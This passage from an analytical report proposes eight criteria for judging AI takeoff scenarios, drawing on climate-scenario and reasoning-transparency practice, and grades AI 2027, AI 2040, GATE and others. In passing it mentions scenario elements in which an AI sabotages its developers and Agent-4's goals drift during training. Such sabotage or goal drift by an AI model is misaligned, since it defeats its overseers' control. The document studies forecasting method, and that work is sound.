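Treating the worst case, RCP8.5, as the forecast more than doubles the apparent effect of policy and new technology. A scenario based on current policies leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5 but only about 0.7°C less than the average baseline.

The correction took a long time. Critics asked in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2022 the IPCC concluded, as quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, that such scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but are not typical business-as-usual projections. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged emissions that high to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather and colleagues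 add that severe warming is still possible. Even the current-policy scenario has about a 2% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100.

Van Vuuren and colleagues designed seven new emissions scenarios. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and decline to give probabilities, because the methods for estimating them involve choices that many researchers don't share. But they do say that the highest scenario is meant to be as high as plausible, which makes it less likely than those in the middle. They also state the assumptions behind the scenarios, such as that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions.

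Even without giving probabilities, AI scenario writers could at least tell readers whether a scenario is near the middle of what they expect or at the edge. *AI 2027* added its note about this seven months after publication, when many readers had already taken 2027 as the forecast. Climate scientists have an advantage because they can calculate warming from emissions using well-tested physics. Nobody has equally good equations for predicting AI abilities from effective compute.

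### Reasoning transparency

In guidance for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser starts from the idea that readers of an analysis want to know how far to change their minds. Authors should open with their main conclusions and show which considerations matter most. For each major claim, they should say how confident they are and what supports it, such as a careful study, a quick skim, an expert's opinion or an intuition.

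A scenario can state where an estimate or assumption came from in very few words. Muehlhauser once guessed that a better way to measure sleep might cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and added that such figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers which assumptions he had found persuasive before he began the research, so that nobody would mistake them for findings. Kokotajlo's 2027 median would have benefited from a similar note, because it predated the timelines model that appeared to support it.

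These habits suit single estimates better than chains of causes. An author can be open about a guess without explaining why one event leads to the next.

### Eight criteria

No organisation has adopted the criteria proposed below. They borrow from all three fields, except for the rule for giving up a scenario, which this report adds.

1. State the purpose. The scenario passes if a reader can tell, for each major event, whether the author expects it, recommends it or merely considers it possible. *AI 2040* falls short because readers can't tell whether the team wants humans to hand over control as early as 2040 or just thinks nothing slower is feasible.

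2. Name every causal link. For each step, a reader should be able to find the cause, the direction of the effect and roughly how long it takes, which corresponds to level three of the five levels of specification. The committee vote in *AI 2027* fails because the same warning signs lead to opposite results.

3. Give a source and a range for each parameter. "My guess" counts as a source if the author says so. The first *AI 2027* timelines model failed when it treated as certain that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time.

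4. List the bottlenecks and the omitted causes. They should be in one place, with a note on whether each omission makes the forecast too early or too late. I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines designing better machines fails, because it mentions nothing that could prevent one.

5. Test the structure as well as the numbers. The author should remove or replace part of the mechanism and report the new result. Whitfill and Wu pass because they published a second specification that reversed their conclusion about chips. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model falls short because users can't remove its hidden link between hard and easy tasks without rewriting the code.

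6. Keep the text, graphs and code in agreement. Anyone who runs the code or redoes the arithmetic should get what the text reports, and definitions should stay the same throughout. The Centre for Future Generations slips here. Its list of parameters defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but its explanation of the discarded combinations defines it as at least a year. One of those combinations pairs a narrow lead with a clear front-runner, and the two conflict only under the first definition.

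7. Make dated, discriminating predictions, with a rule for giving up the scenario. At least one prediction should be something that rival explanations don't imply, and the author should say in advance which result would refute the mechanism instead of just delaying it. For example, an author might promise to drop the claim that automated coding drives takeoff if research is less than 1.3 times as fast a year after coding is automated. *AI 2027* fails because its team can keep lowering its estimate of the pace.

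8. Name the decisions the scenario bears on. The author should say who has to decide, what the options are, and which link would change the best choice if it turned out differently. A scenario that ends by urging governments to "prepare" for superintelligence would fail.

Most of these apply to every scenario, including the one about parameters if a story contains numbers. The exceptions depend on the scenario's purpose.

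Someone making a prediction can test its structure by changing the equations or the plot. In an exploratory set, the scenarios already vary the structure, but the writers have to explain which combinations they excluded. Anyone recommending a plan should compare it with at least one other plan.

Only predictive scenarios have to meet the full requirement for dated predictions. A set of exploratory scenarios needs signs by which readers could recognize which path the world is on, but not dates for them. A scenario that recommends a plan needs dates by which the plan should have produced certain results, and a point at which its supporters should try something else.

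Recommendations and explorations should always name a decision. A prediction can help with decisions its authors never thought of, so it needs to name one only if they urge people to act on it.

### The criteria applied

*AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model are predictions, and *AI 2040* is a recommendation. *GATE* and the work of Cunningham and colleagues are mainly explorations, though both include some forecasts.

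The supplements to *AI 2040* fill some of the gaps in its story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points to a separate takeoff supplement that models how capabilities progress. In their introduction to a podcast episode on the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

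The grades below are judgements. "Part" means that the work meets the test for some of its main claims but not others.

| Criterion | *AI 2027*, story only | *AI 2027* with supplements | *AI 2040* | AI Futures Model | *GATE* | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pass: aims for predictive accuracy | Pass: same aim | Part: hard to tell wishes from expectations | Pass: forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Part: for exploring, but partly offered as a forecast | Pass: derives conditions for self-sustaining acceleration |
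| Causal links | Part: clear technical steps, unexplained vote | Part: more technical detail, nothing on governments | Part: detailed treaty, unclear reasons for signing | Pass: equations for all stages, including training delays | Part: a planner stands in for investors | Part: every arrow named, but no delays |
| Parameters | Fail: few sources or ranges | Part: wide ranges, but the 10% was at first certain | Part: estimates for chips, not for politics | Pass: ranges, with guesses labelled | Pass: ranges and reasons in appendices | Pass: sources, and a list of missing data |
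| Bottlenecks and omissions | Part: experiments slow research, but no list | Part: experiments count in the takeoff forecast, not the timelines model | Part: covers hidden chips, not a government takeover of AI companies | Pass: names missing causes and their likely effects | Pass: long section on limitations | Pass: five possible bottlenecks |
| Structure | Part: two endings that depend on one vote | Part: two timelines models with shared errors | Part: other plans sketched, one worked out | Part: three ways to date automated coding, one account of what follows | Part: optional add-ons, but automation never stalls | Pass: a series of richer models |
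| Agreement | Part: small errors in arithmetic | Fail: benchmark curve never entered the code | Part: a large slip in a footnote | Part: unclear about slowdowns until August | Part: some results may be solver errors | Part: uplift and capability scores come from different models |
| Predictions and rule | Part: many dates, no rule | Part: graded in public, no rule | Part: dated, but mostly conditional on a treaty | Part: dated, no rule | Fail: a miss wouldn't count against the automation equations | Part: a measurable threshold, but somewhere from 7% to 15% |
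| Decisions | Not required | Not required | Pass: whether to seek a treaty, and how to verify it | Not required | Part: can test taxes and caps, but has no governments | Pass: which data companies should publish |

Two of the grades for agreement need explanation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a footnote in *AI 2040* in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The team must have meant 200-fold, since 200 orders of magnitude is a one followed by 200 zeros. Epoch AI warns in its documentation for *GATE* that the program sometimes fails to find the best solution for the planner, so a surprising result may come from the solver and not the economics. Users can check by changing the parameters slightly and seeing whether the result jumps. Epoch AI also says the model's numerical predictions are much less reliable than the broad patterns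 it produces.

The supplements raise *AI 2027*'s grade for parameters but lower its grade for agreement, because a longer publication with code has more places where two statements can conflict. Neither *AI 2027* nor the AI Futures Model has a rule for when to abandon its mechanism. So when METR's November figures implied a larger acceleration than the forecasters had thought likely, the forecasters had to decide, after seeing the result, whether to keep the equations and change the parameters.

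Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because an account that covers more has more opportunities to fail. Cunningham and colleagues do best partly because they don't predict a date, a treaty or what an AI would want, all of which *AI 2027* covers. The grades are most useful for comparing two accounts of the same link, or for finding the part of a scenario that needs the most work.

### Would the standard do more harm than good?

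If authors have to give a range for every parameter, some will make ranges up, and readers may trust the result more because it looks scientific. One critic of the *AI 2027* supplements worried that some people would see page after page of numbers, feel unable to argue with them, and be convinced.

The criterion makes false precision harder in one respect, since a single number without a range fails. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of 95 years for the last step to superintelligence sounds like a measurement if the reader doesn't know that the interval runs to a million years. Readers tend to remember the median and forget the interval, so the interval belongs in the summary and not just in an appendix. If an author has no basis for even a range, they can follow the IPCC and give only the direction of the effect.

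A guess passes if the author labels it as one, so the standard shouldn't punish people for guessing honestly. Muehlhauser's sleep estimate would pass. So would the dates that the *AI 2027* forecasters typed into their simulation, if the write-up had clearly labelled them as adjusted by judgement.

But the standard does penalize openness in another way. titotal could find the unused benchmark curve only because the forecasters had published their code. If they had kept it private, *AI 2027* with its supplements might have been graded higher for agreement. Readers can partly correct for this by treating an error that outsiders found and the authors fixed as less serious than code nobody has been able to check. They also shouldn't give a team a good grade for agreement just because it published nothing that could contradict its claims.

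Some of the most important mechanisms have no numbers, and a standard that excluded them would favour whatever is easiest to measure. Nobody can estimate how an AI's goals change during training, or how a committee would weigh the danger of its own AI against fear of China. The criterion for causal links therefore requires a cause, a direction and a rough delay, but not a parameter. The account of Agent-4's goals in *AI 2027* meets this criterion fairly well.

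The committee vote could also meet this requirement. The scenario could state that members switch to a slowdown once two separate teams have confirmed sabotage, that they are less willing to switch if their lead over China is under two months, and that the decision takes about two weeks. It could add that all of this is a guess based on tabletop exercises. These details are invented, but they would be more useful than saying the vote could go either way, because someone could dispute each of them and a company could decide to have a second team ready to check for sabotage.

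The standard can't do much about mechanisms nobody has thought of. A long list of omissions may even reassure readers that nothing else is missing. Mastrandrea and colleagues' warning about structural uncertainty applies to the list as well as the model.

The hardest objection to answer is the amount of work required. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*, and a smaller team could not do the same. Grimm and colleagues report that a typical ODD description takes 5 to 10 pages, and that the most complex models need more than 30 or 40. Muehlhauser describes a GiveWell charity review with 125 endnotes as an extreme that most analysts shouldn't try to match. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains in *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* that it no longer considers sharing nearly all of its reasoning an appropriate goal for itself, though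 it still thinks the goal is right for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public.

That distinction would work for takeoff scenarios. A group asking governments to sign a treaty owes its readers more documentation than a blogger thinking through one possible future. Authors can also save effort by concentrating on the inputs that most affect the result. Two of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters explained most of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, and a single input mattered far more than any other in Tadepalli's model. Documenting those few inputs well would help readers more than a sentence on each of the others. When authors revise a model, they can describe only the changes, which Grimm and colleagues also allow.

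A small team could fit the essentials on one page: the scenario's purpose, the causal chain with its weakest link marked, the few parameters that most affect the result, the largest omission, and one prediction with a rule for when to abandon the mechanism. Anyone who can't fill in that page can still publish the scenario, as long as they present it as a way to get people thinking and not as a forecast or a plan.
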